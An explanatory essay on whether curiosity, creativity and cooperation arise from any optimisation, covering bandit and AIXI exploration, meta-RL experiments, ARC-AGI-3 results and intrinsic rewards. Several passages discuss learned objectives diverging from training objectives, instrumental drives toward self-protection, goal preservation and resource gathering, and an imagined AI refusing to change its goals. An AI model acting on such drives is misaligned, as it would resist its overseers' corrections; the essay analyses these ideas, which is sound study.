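# Whether curiosity, creativity and cooperation follow from optimisation

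## What it would mean for curiosity or cooperation to be universal

People share curiosity, creativity and cooperation, to differing degrees, with many other animals. Some writers hold that enough optimisation will produce these traits in any mind, because they are effective. Others hold that the traits arose from the history of one line of primates, and that a mind with a different history would do the same work by other means.

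### Optimisation and what it builds

In this dispute, optimisation means any process that keeps or chooses whatever scores better on some measure. The oldest example is natural selection, in which organisms that leave more descendants pass on more of their genes, without anyone having to intend the result. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, in which a program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how to change each of its numerical weights slightly to reduce that error, makes the changes and repeats the process. In planning, a single agent predicts the results of various courses of action and chooses the one with the best predicted result.

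Selection and gradient descent sometimes produce agents that are themselves planners. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what, if anything, it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible shapes, but the cap itself performs no search. A trained network may be like the cap, or it may run its own search towards an internal objective, which need not match the objective used to train it. In the paper's toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score would be the same either way. The difference would show only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

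Hubinger and colleagues' other example is the human brain. Natural selection favoured organisms roughly according to how many copies of their genes they left behind, yet few people care about the frequency of their genes, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues say the analogy would not stand up to intense scrutiny, but it is hard to fault as proof that such a mismatch can happen.

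*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, by trial and error with no built-in planning procedure. The agent's internal activity contained plans that predicted the later effects of its moves, and intervening on those plans changed what it did. The plans emerged during training, together with an ability to do better when given extra computation. Training that rewarded success at a puzzle therefore produced an agent that plans. For curiosity, this means that the claim that training rewards finding things out is separate from the claim that the agent wants to find things out, and each needs its own evidence.

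### Convergent, contingent, human-specific

A convergent trait arises in many separate optimisation processes with different starting points. A contingent trait appears only given particular ancestry, surroundings or accidents. Human-specific traits are the narrowest sort of contingent trait, because the only known way to produce them is through human history. Nobody can survey all possible minds, so "universal" in practice has to mean convergent across a very wide range of starting points and dependent on few other conditions.

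*Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* interprets the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould as using "contingency" to mean both that unpredictable events affect the course of evolution and that some paths open only after certain earlier events. The second can hold without the first, since a trait might depend entirely on what a species' ancestors were like and still evolve quite reliably once those ancestors exist.

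Whether a trait is universal also depends a lot on how finely one describes it. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, notes that individual mutations are unpredictable but that some predictability can emerge at higher levels over long periods. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity, make a similar point about machines in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book on the subject. A submarine moves through water without swimming, and a robot arm lifts things without blood. Moving through water is a plausible convergent trait, and swimming is how certain bodies do it.

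### Behaviour, drive and terminal value

Soares had drawn the same distinction for curiosity in a post titled *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He observed that people use the word for behaviours that help in figuring out the world, for an evolved drive that makes humans behave that way, and for something humans care about for its own sake (a terminal value). The distinction also applies to creativity and cooperation.

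| | Behaviour | Drive | Terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | A robot checks an odd sensor reading because a fault could stop it working | A raccoon fiddles with a sealed container in the trash | A person thinks knowledge worth having even if no use ever comes of it |
| Creativity | A planning program finds a route to its goal that nobody had tried | A child keeps building new shapes out of blocks with no prize on offer | A painter wants there to be new paintings, whoever paints them |
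| Cooperation | A trader keeps a contract because a breach would cost later business | A bystander winces at a stranger's injury and moves to help | A donor gives in secret because she wants the stranger to do well |

Soares first considers survival. A robot sent for coffee has to avoid trucks because it can't fetch the coffee if it is wrecked, but it can do that by working out the consequences, without fearing death. Soares accepts that, similarly, a mind that must learn a great deal about the world probably has to notice its surprises and investigate them until it can explain them. He rejects the inference that a mind that needs this behaviour must value curiosity for itself, but leaves open whether an AI might develop something vaguely like a human drive.

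One reader of the post objected that this describes a finished mind and ignores how it developed. A superintelligence could behave curiously because it planned to, but a system still in training cannot plan so well, and a built-in drive is an effective way to improve it. The objection applies only to the middle column. Drives could be common because they help during learning, even if a sufficiently good planner could later do without them, but that would not make curiosity a terminal value.

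While exploration is useful, the columns look the same from outside. Once it stops being useful, an agent that explored only for that reason should stop, whereas an agent with a drive should carry on for a while, as people do with puzzle games. A drive does not require a matching goal. Hunger, for example, gets nutrients into animals that have no notion of nutrients. Terminal value is harder to detect, and the best sign is probably how an agent responds to an offer to add or remove the drive. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a pill that makes people delight in opening car doors. People open car doors to go places and have no reason to take the pill. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind that investigated things only because it was useful would see human-style curiosity the same way.

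### The capabilities with the best claim

The capabilities that people most often call universal are prediction, memory, planning, exploration and acquiring resources. The evidence and arguments that they are universal are much stronger for some than for others.

Prediction has a theorem behind it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that receives goals made of several sub-goals in sequence, or of alternatives. A maintenance robot, for instance, may either carry out a long repair or go and find an engineer. The choice between the two carries information about which is likelier to succeed. By putting many such either-or goals to the agent and recording its choices, an observer can work out the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A table of all those probabilities is a world model, in the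 sense that one could simulate the environment from it. The error in each recovered probability obeys

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability, $\hat{P}$ the recovered one, $n$ the greatest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle, and $\delta$ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Take an action whose outcome is a coin toss, so that $P$ is 0.5. For a perfect agent that handles 51 sub-goals the error is at most 0.1. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as it might, the bound loosens to about 0.14, and at 5,001 sub-goals it tightens again to about 0.014. Even a clumsy agent, then, must carry an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

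The result does not cover agents that optimise only for the immediate outcome of their next action. These agents need no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the environment can be recovered from even a perfect one. Agents may also fail to learn about rare events. The original proof assumes a finite, unchanging and fully visible environment in which every state is reachable from every other, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly hidden environments and to less general agents.

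The theorem also does not show that curiosity is universal. It holds however the agent became competent, so the agent's model could come from its own exploration or from records that somebody else collected. Exploration is therefore a weaker candidate for universality than prediction, and memory is conditional too. A comment on Soares's post explains that agents will not learn to explore an environment they can master without exploring. They also will not learn to use memory if things change too fast for memories to help, or so slowly that a fixed set of responses is enough. The Sokoban agent shows that training can produce planning without being designed to, but most organisms manage without planning. Plants, according to Hubinger and colleagues, only carry out rules of thumb that selection installed.

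The case for expecting AI systems to acquire resources is that resources are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and gather resources. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, because those means raise the chance of achieving almost any final goal. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because a convergent means need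 not involve an inner push, as when modern humans file tax returns. He also noted that learning takes time and effort, so an agent with reliable expert advice may want little knowledge of its own. Similarly, the sea squirt larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He says we cannot assume that a superintelligence would have final values such as scientific curiosity or benevolent concern for others. On this view, cooperation as a means is precarious, because an agent that cooperates for gain will stop when it can gain more by not cooperating. He does allow that usefulness can sometimes produce a final value. An agent whose goals others can inspect might adopt keeping its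 word as a final goal, because partners would then trust it. This requires that the agent can change its own goals and that others can verify the change, so it would not apply to every agent.

### Candidates for the human-specific list

Humour is perhaps the clearest candidate, since scientists still dispute what it evolved to do. Boredom has a more obvious use, keeping people out of ruts, but a mind could do that by calculating how long to keep trying new options. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that wants only tasty cheesecake. It spends a million years and one galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, then makes the best one for ever. It has explored as much as its goal requires, and the repetition does not bore it.

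An agent could likewise make discoveries without delighting in them, by calculating what to investigate. It would estimate the value of information, meaning how much better it can expect to do by choosing with the information than without it, and investigate whenever that value outweighs what it would give up to get the information. Human delight does not reliably favour true explanations. People long found an angry Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, while students who learn the real one are often bored by the mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute general kindness, the sort that extends beyond kin and useful allies, to an accident of ancestry.

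These arguments rely heavily on imagined minds. An imagined mind can show that a trait is not logically necessary, but we have to observe real optimisation to learn how often it produces the trait. Yudkowsky and Soares make more cautious claims than their title suggests. They think a superintelligence would most likely use pure calculation in place of curiosity, and they concede that language models might acquire some useful strategies as terminal values, as humans did.

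### What would count as evidence

The most familiar evidence for convergence is that separate lineages facing the same problem arrive at similar solutions. These lineages may not be fully independent, however. Orgogozo reports, from a survey of published cases in animals, plants and yeasts, that similar traits have often evolved through separate mutations in the same genes. Part of the resemblance may therefore come from genes inherited from a common ancestor. The problem is greater for language models because they learn from human writing. A generous language model is weak evidence about whether generosity would arise in a mind with no human source.

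A rerun from the same start is a cleaner test. Gould proposed it as a thought experiment, quoted in *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution*, in which we rewind life's tape to some past time, such as the seas that left the Burgess Shale fossils, erase everything since and let it run again. If every replay closely resembled the real history, that history more or less had to happen. Gould doubted that a million replays would produce anything like *Homo sapiens*. Researchers can't rerun the Earth, but they can rerun evolution in bacteria and software. Identical starts isolate the effect of chance. To find out how much depends on history, researchers must vary the start and keep the challenge the same. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* reports that how these gut bacteria adapted depended on their genetic background.

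Experimenters can also remove a condition and see whether the trait disappears. The same long comment under Soares's post lists four conditions for curiosity: surroundings with some novelty but not too much, an ability to turn learning into reward, a life long enough to make learning worthwhile, and a memory for what is learned. The commenter argues that if any one is missing, curiosity is no longer useful and does not emerge. The comment adds that plants are never curious and that the young are much more curious than the old. This fits the list but does not test it, since plants and the old differ from their comparisons in many other ways. A test would change one condition and leave the rest alone. Even a clean result would directly show only a change in behaviour. To establish a drive, researchers would also have to remove the benefit of the behaviour, or intervene inside the agent as they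 did with Sokoban.

### The main positions

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's CTO of technology and society, is closest to the universalist view. According to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, he regards cooperation, through mergers between organisms, as the creative engine of evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares are furthest from that view, and in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* they doubt that even a second run of primate evolution would reliably produce kindness. Beren Millidge thinks that empathy follows naturally from how brains learn what is rewarding and did not have to evolve for its social benefits. *Against empathy-by-default* quotes him and disagrees. Omohundro and Bostrom expect advanced agents to converge on similar means of reaching their goals, but Bostrom warns against expecting those goals to match humanity's.

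Biologists have had a similar dispute. Simon Conway Morris argued against Gould that evolution does repeat itself, because a finite set of niches poses problems with a finite number of engineering solutions. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* treats both chance and convergence as undeniable and examines which circumstances make evolution repeat. Curiosity and cooperation could likewise follow from optimisation in some circumstances and not others, in which case both sides of the debate about them would have to qualify their original claims.

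## Agents that explore although nothing rewards novelty

An agent that seeks only to maximise its total reward can have reason to try something new. Suppose it has $N$ pulls left and two levers to choose from. It knows that the first gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. Nobody has tried the second, which has a 0.1 probability of always giving 1 and a 0.9 probability of always giving 0.

If it ignores the unknown lever, it earns $0.6N$. If it tests the lever once, it has one chance in ten of finding the better lever and collecting 1 on all $N$ pulls. In the other nine cases the test earns nothing, and the agent goes back to the sure lever for the remaining $N-1$ pulls. Its average total is

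$$0.1N + 0.9 \times 0.6(N-1) = 0.64N - 0.54$$

Testing therefore adds 0.04 to the average total for every pull left and subtracts a fixed 0.54, so it raises the total when $N \geq 14$. With 13 pulls left, a test would lower the average total from 7.80 to 7.78. With 14, it would raise the total from 8.40 to 8.42, and with 100, from 60 to 63.46.

The gain disappears if the agent cannot remember the result. At every pull, an agent with no memory knows only that the unknown lever is worth 0.1 on average, so its best plan is never to pull it. The same plan is best for an agent that remembers everything but counts only its next payoff. If the pulls never end and an agent gives each payoff a fraction $\gamma$ of the weight of the one before, the same calculation shows that it should test the unknown lever only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.926.

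After one pull, the agent knows whether the lever works and has nothing left to find out. Someone who saw only that pull might call the agent curious, because it gave up a certain reward of 0.6 to try a lever that probably does nothing. Afterwards, the agent pulls the lever for the reward if it works and never pulls it again if it doesn't.

The agent's starting beliefs matter as much as its horizon. If the chance of a good lever is $q$ instead of 0.1, testing is worthwhile when $N$ is greater than $1.5(1-q)/q$. The agent therefore needs at least 149 pulls to justify testing if the chance is one in a hundred, and at least 1,499 if it is one in a thousand. Two agents that have the same goal and calculate equally well can explore very differently because their starting beliefs differ.

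### Calculation in place of curiosity

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares also use the textbook case of levers to argue that a mind can investigate without delighting in discovery. The lever agent calculates the value of information from the two possible answers, one of which is worth an extra 0.4 a pull and the other nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a calculating mind could explore even though the benefits of finding something out often can't be estimated. The obvious objection is that such a mind would walk past an odd patch of dirt, while a curious person digs it up for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. They reply that the person's sense of what to investigate is already a rough estimate, which natural selection honed on many past cases. People become very curious about a squawking noise in the bathroom, slightly curious about discoloured ground,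 and not at all curious about waking to find a hand still attached to their wrist. Another mind could study cases like these, form a general idea of information that turns out useful for unforeseen reasons, and adopt a policy, such as always investigating squawks but digging only where it takes little effort. It could adjust the policy as results came in, and even include some random exploration.

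This seems right for a mind that already has a record of surprising finds to study. It does less to explain how a young mind without such a record would start exploring, or why it would collect one. Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly talking about superintelligence, which they expect to generalise from far fewer examples than evolution needed.

They treat boredom the same way. Their cheesecake eater is in effect a lever agent with an enormous $N$. It has a billion galaxies, so it can devote one to research and keep the rest for eating the best cheesecake it finds. It will eat that cheesecake so many times that even a tiny improvement in taste justifies a long search. It tries only things that might plausibly be the best cheesecake, which rules out sugar cubes, and it stops when the expected improvement becomes negligible. During the search it also tries any technology with the slightest chance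 of helping, so it doesn't stagnate technically. The example assumes that the agent's tastes don't change. If the best recipe could change over time, the same calculation would favour going back to check occasionally.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI rewarded for random exploration early in training might develop its own instincts and desires for finding things out. These could be messy and conflict with each other, though probably not in the way human curiosity does. They think such an AI might later replace these drives with a calculation, and so avoid wasting effort on useless puzzle games.

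That last step seems to me the weakest in their essay, because another of their examples counts against it. They imagine an AI that wants only titanium cubes and refuses to become a happiness-seeker because it would then make fewer cubes. An AI that had come to value exploring for its own sake could likewise refuse to give up its curiosity because it would then explore less. Their argument better explains why a mind without curiosity would not choose to add it.

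### How an ideal agent can stop too early

Calculation can replace curiosity only if it leads the agent to explore enough. The clearest test case is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and that no real computer could run. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each a prior weight. It updates the weights by Bayes's rule as it observes more, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

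Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally, at least on average, in any computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), the key to his proof is that AIXI at some point stops exploring, and the result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising because people normally assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way.

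Their own proof uses two buttons to show the difficulty. In one world, "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays nothing, so an agent that learns to play well must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second world is identical until some late date, after which a long enough unbroken run of "down" unlocks a payoff of 1 for ever. The agent never makes such a run, so it can't tell the two worlds apart and keeps collecting 0.5 when it could have had 1.

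Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad enough prior can stop AIXI from taking even one exploratory action. They begin with any rule that a computer can follow, such as "always pull the left lever". Next they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule and pays nothing ever again once it disobeys. They give this punishing environment a prior weight of $1/2$, and the ordinary mixture of environments a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. As long as the agent obeys, both predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can ever shift the balance between them. The agent goes on believing in the punishment with probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most it can expect from disobeying is

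$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

The agent therefore obeys whenever it expects obedience to bring a reward of more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, it is 99% sure that disobedience means zero reward forever, so it will stay with a lever that gives 0.02 and never try the next one. On a task that gives a point for each correctly predicted binary digit, such a prior can keep AIXI following a rule that gets one digit in three right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. The agent may still predict the results of its own actions very accurately, because it is ignorant only about actions it never takes.

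Leike and Hutter built these priors to cause problems and call them unnatural, but they report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify natural ones. Their results also have exceptions. If the agent can always get from any state to any other, and its horizon grows without limit, the Bayesian calculation eventually leads to optimal behaviour. The lever example with no irreversible mistakes and unlimited pulls is such a case.

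AIXI's choices are correct by its own beliefs, but it fails a standard that requires an agent to end up acting optimally in whatever environment it is in. For example, a lever agent that puts the chance of a good lever at one in a thousand is right, by its own beliefs, to leave the lever untried with 100 pulls left, even if the lever is in fact good. To meet the standard, researchers have had to add exploration beyond what maximising expected reward calls for. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that "gets distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness". Inq is more likely to go on an expedition the more it expects to learn from it. Because it decides partly by chance, Lattimore and Hutter's proof about agents with deterministic rules does not apply to it.

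More exploration is not always better, though. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent which explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become incapacitated, meaning that it loses every opportunity to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. Such an agent keeps trying everything, so whatever remains possible eventually happens. In a dangerous world, it may therefore be sensible for an agent to stop exploring early. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for the mentor's help more often when there is more to learn.

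### When training produces exploration

Unlike AIXI, whose calculation is built in, animals and trained networks have only what selection or training gave them. The long comment under *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, which gives four conditions for curiosity, is about agents like these. The writer Gwern Branwen very probably wrote it, since *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, an essay on his website, contains almost the same text. Branwen sums up his view in the slogan "Reward is Enough".

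The lever problem also shows why his other conditions matter, besides memory and a long enough life. Novelty has to be moderate because, if every unknown lever were a dud, selection could build in a habit of avoiding them. If instead the unknown lever's payoff were redrawn at random before every pull, the agent could learn nothing about the next pull from the last one, so testing would never help. The agent must also be able to act on what it learns. A plant, for example, could not move to a better lever even if it discovered one.

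These conditions apply to an individual, but Branwen points out that groups of machines can avoid some of them. Suppose fourteen agents have one pull each, take turns and can see each other's results. None of them would test the unknown lever for its own benefit, but the group does better if the first one does. Networks that pool experience likewise don't have to make up within one lifetime for what they lose while learning. They can also practise in simulation or learn from records of what humans have tried, including, Branwen suggests, many thousands of years' worth of video of people doing foolish stunts.

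The best method for such a group may make each agent look incurious. In posterior sampling, each agent receives one hypothesis about the world and acts as if it were certain until the agent succeeds or fails, and the shared model learns from the outcome. The group explores a great deal, although each agent pursues only its own hypothesis. Branwen argues for this in an essay but does not test it experimentally. If he is right, exploration could be very widespread among minds even if curious individuals were not.

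### Greedy agents in the laboratory

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) tested conditions much like Branwen's. It used meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains by trial and error on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. The agent was the 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.2, retrained to predict the value of each available action. It received no bonus for novelty or for reducing uncertainty.

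In one task the agent chose among three levers, each with its own chance of giving a reward. In the other, Frozen Lake, it had to cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes, with more reward for arriving sooner. The levers' chances or the map stayed the same for a block of episodes and then changed. Rentschler and Roberts varied the average length of a block and the number of tokens (chunks of recorded experience) that the agent could look back over. They also trained agents that gave no weight to rewards in later episodes. The scores below run from 0 for random play to 1 for an agent given the answer in advance.

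| Setting | Three levers | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes per block, 1,024 tokens of memory | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Blocks cut to 10 episodes | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Blocks cut to 3 episodes | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Blocks cut to 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory cut to 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory cut to 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory cut to 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |
| No weight on later episodes | little change | 0.408 |

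With long blocks and ample memory, the agent beat two standard methods that are designed to explore. Thompson sampling, which draws a guess at random from its current beliefs and acts on it, scored 0.614 on the levers. The other method, which usually takes the best-looking option but sometimes picks at random, scored 0.499. Without either repetition or memory, the agent did about as well as random play.

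The scores measure how much exploring helped more directly than how much the agent explored. When the levers changed after every episode, the two standard methods also scored around zero, although they explore whether or not it helps, so a score near zero doesn't show that the agent had stopped exploring. The record of where it went in Frozen Lake is better evidence. On one map, over ten trials, the agent spent about 9% of its steps in holes during the first three episodes and almost never reached the goal. From the eighth episode on, it spent about 0.2% of its steps in holes and reached the goal regularly. In some trials it found the goal early by luck and then stopped exploring, much as the lever agent would. In others it never found the goal, or wasted time walking into walls.

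Surprisingly, the agent that ignored later episodes still did well on the levers. The calculation for the sure lever and the unknown one implies that such an agent should never test anything. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's predictions vary in a seemingly random way with the details of its recent experience, so that choosing the action with the highest prediction works rather like Thompson sampling, though they say they have not established this theoretically. The task may also discourage exploration less than the sure-lever problem does, since an agent that knows nothing about any of three levers gives up nothing in expectation by trying one. In Frozen Lake, where rewards are further off, giving weight to later episodes clearly helped.

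Calling the agent in these experiments "greedy" needs a further qualification, because Rentschler and Roberts trained it on records of random play and filled its memory with more random play before each test. The agent learned from reward alone that exploring was worthwhile, but it didn't have to produce the random exploration it learned from.

That help may matter a lot. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem for agents that must learn from the task reward both to explore and to use what they find. The agent can't tell whether exploring was useful until it knows how to use what it finds, and it can't learn to use information it hasn't gathered. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that leading methods which maximise total reward get stuck without exploring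 when exploring means giving up early reward. The choice between the sure lever and the unknown lever is such a case, so training may never find the optimal policy, which explores.

Training on reward alone sometimes produces exploration when exploring increases reward. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on a family of levers whose rewards depended on one another. The agent learned to make one exploratory pull that gave no reward, and after that it only exploited. Whether exploration emerges depends on how training proceeds as well as on the conditions in the task.

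### Exploring unfamiliar games

Levers and small grids are very different from the situations in which people show curiosity. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is somewhat more similar. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the aim by playing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation had solved all 135 games by the launch in March 2026.

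*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, describes a scoring system that counts every action a player takes, whether to explore or to carry out a plan. The score for a level is the human player's number of actions divided by the AI's, squared, with a maximum of 1. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A player who kept exploring out of interest after understanding the game would lose marks. The test therefore measures something close to the lever agent's behaviour, which is to find out what is needed and then stop.

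In the April revision of the paper, the best score by a leading model at release was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The original March figures had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 0.37%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, which fits the link between competence and world models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a December article on a Pakistani technology site, reports later scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special test set-up and 72.56% for the winner of a separate competition.

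Memory made a large difference here too. A player that forgets why it made its last move is badly placed to learn from the result. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% when the harness discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% when the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material. This comparison is rough because two settings changed at once. The two scores also may not come from the same games, since OpenAI describes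 the gain as a tripling and these scores imply a nearly fivefold gain.

It is less certain how much of the early failure was a failure to explore. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports on five of the public games rewritten as short strings of text, with the logic kept as close to the originals as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, which suggests that the grids had been part of the problem. But The Decoder's launch report describes a test in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game, with software written by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The model could evidently handle the format, but the strategy did not carry over. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) found that simple tricks, such as repeating a single action, can win all 25 public games. Those games are therefore a poor measure of how much intelligent exploration contributes, though the official scores for Astra come from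 a different set that ARC Prize keeps partly private.

Nobody outside the companies knows what training produced the improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic has not explained its gain, and that it developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public. Staff could have labelled useful moves and recoveries from mistakes in similar puzzles, and reinforcement learning could then have rewarded exploration directly. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than that predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect these results if Opus 5 had been trained on that type of puzzle, but they don't prove that it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra's training only in general terms, as pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment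 work. These models clearly explore unfamiliar games well, but if their training rewarded exploratory moves directly, they are not examples of exploration arising from the pursuit of reward in the game alone.

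## Agents that are rewarded for novelty

Exploration can emerge from the pursuit of reward, but designers can also encourage it directly with an intrinsic reward, a bonus for novelty, surprise or learning that is added to the reward for the task. An agent with this bonus will sometimes explore when it should be working on the task. Whether the benefit outweighs this drawback depends on the agent's limits as much as on its surroundings.

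### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a search problem. They separate fitness, the score by which evolution or a designer judges an agent's whole life, from reward, the signal that the agent itself learns to maximise. For a given learning agent $A$, they look for the reward function $r^*$ that leads to the highest average fitness:

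$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),\,e\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $e$ is an environment drawn from a range $P$, $h$ is the history of one agent's life there while it learns from $r$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life. Singh, Lewis and Barto had proposed the framework earlier, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, because the standard theory of reinforcement learning does not specify where rewards come from. A reward that copies fitness is always one of the candidates, so the best reward does at least as well on average. The experiments show how much better it can do and what it rewards.

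In one test world, walls divide a grid of nine squares into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor. The agent, drawn as a bird, gains one unit of fitness for each worm it eats. A new worm then appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The bird can't see a worm until they are on the same square.

This bird counts what has followed each action in each situation, builds a model from the counts and computes the best policy for that model at every step. But a situation includes only the bird's position, whether it is hungry and whether there is a worm on its square, so it plans without any record of which corridors it has just found empty.

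The researchers let its reward combine two terms:

$$r=\beta_F\,\phi_F+\beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

The first term rewards eating, since $\phi_F$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise. In the second, $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The part in brackets is 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred, so the bird gains most by doing what it has not done for a long time.

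The search produced $\beta_F = 0.147$ and $\beta_c = 0.989$. With these values, the bird gets a reward of about 0.49 for repeating an action after only two steps, more than three times its reward for eating. It hunted far better with these unusual rewards. The second column of results below comes from *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), in which Sorg, Singh and Lewis repeated the experiment over 200,000 steps and added a bird that keeps track of where it has looked.

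| Agent | Worms in a life of 10,000 steps | Worms per 10,000 steps in the longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60.5 | 60 |
| Reward for eating only | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Best reward, with the novelty bonus | 408.7 | 745 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked, no bonus | not tested | 1,153 |

The bird with a reward only for eating typically gets stuck after its first worm. Its model wrongly predicts food in places where it found food before, and it has no incentive to look elsewhere, so it does much worse than a bird that moves at random. The bird with the bonus has the same faulty model, but it explores the other corridors because the reward for neglected actions grows. The bird that keeps track of where it has looked needs no bonus, and eats about 50% more worms than the bird with one.

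Sorg and colleagues also varied how far ahead the bird could plan, this time letting it see the worm. Looking eight steps ahead was always enough to find a way to the next meal, so a bird that could do this behaved as well as possible when rewarded only for eating, and a bonus could not improve it. A bird that could not look ahead at all acted at random whatever its reward. Between these extremes, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead.

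Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the benefit of an extra reward shrinks to nothing as an agent's limits disappear. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about human desires. Someone who fully understood the causes and statistics of the world would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants, but for someone without that understanding, it helps to want food and sex as well.

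The other test world produced something more like play. It has two boxes in the corners of a larger grid, and food appears only in closed boxes. Once the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one for this version reduced the penalty for being hungry from 0.05 to 0.01 whenever a box was half open. These agents spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, so they were ready when food appeared. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents did not take the time to eat.

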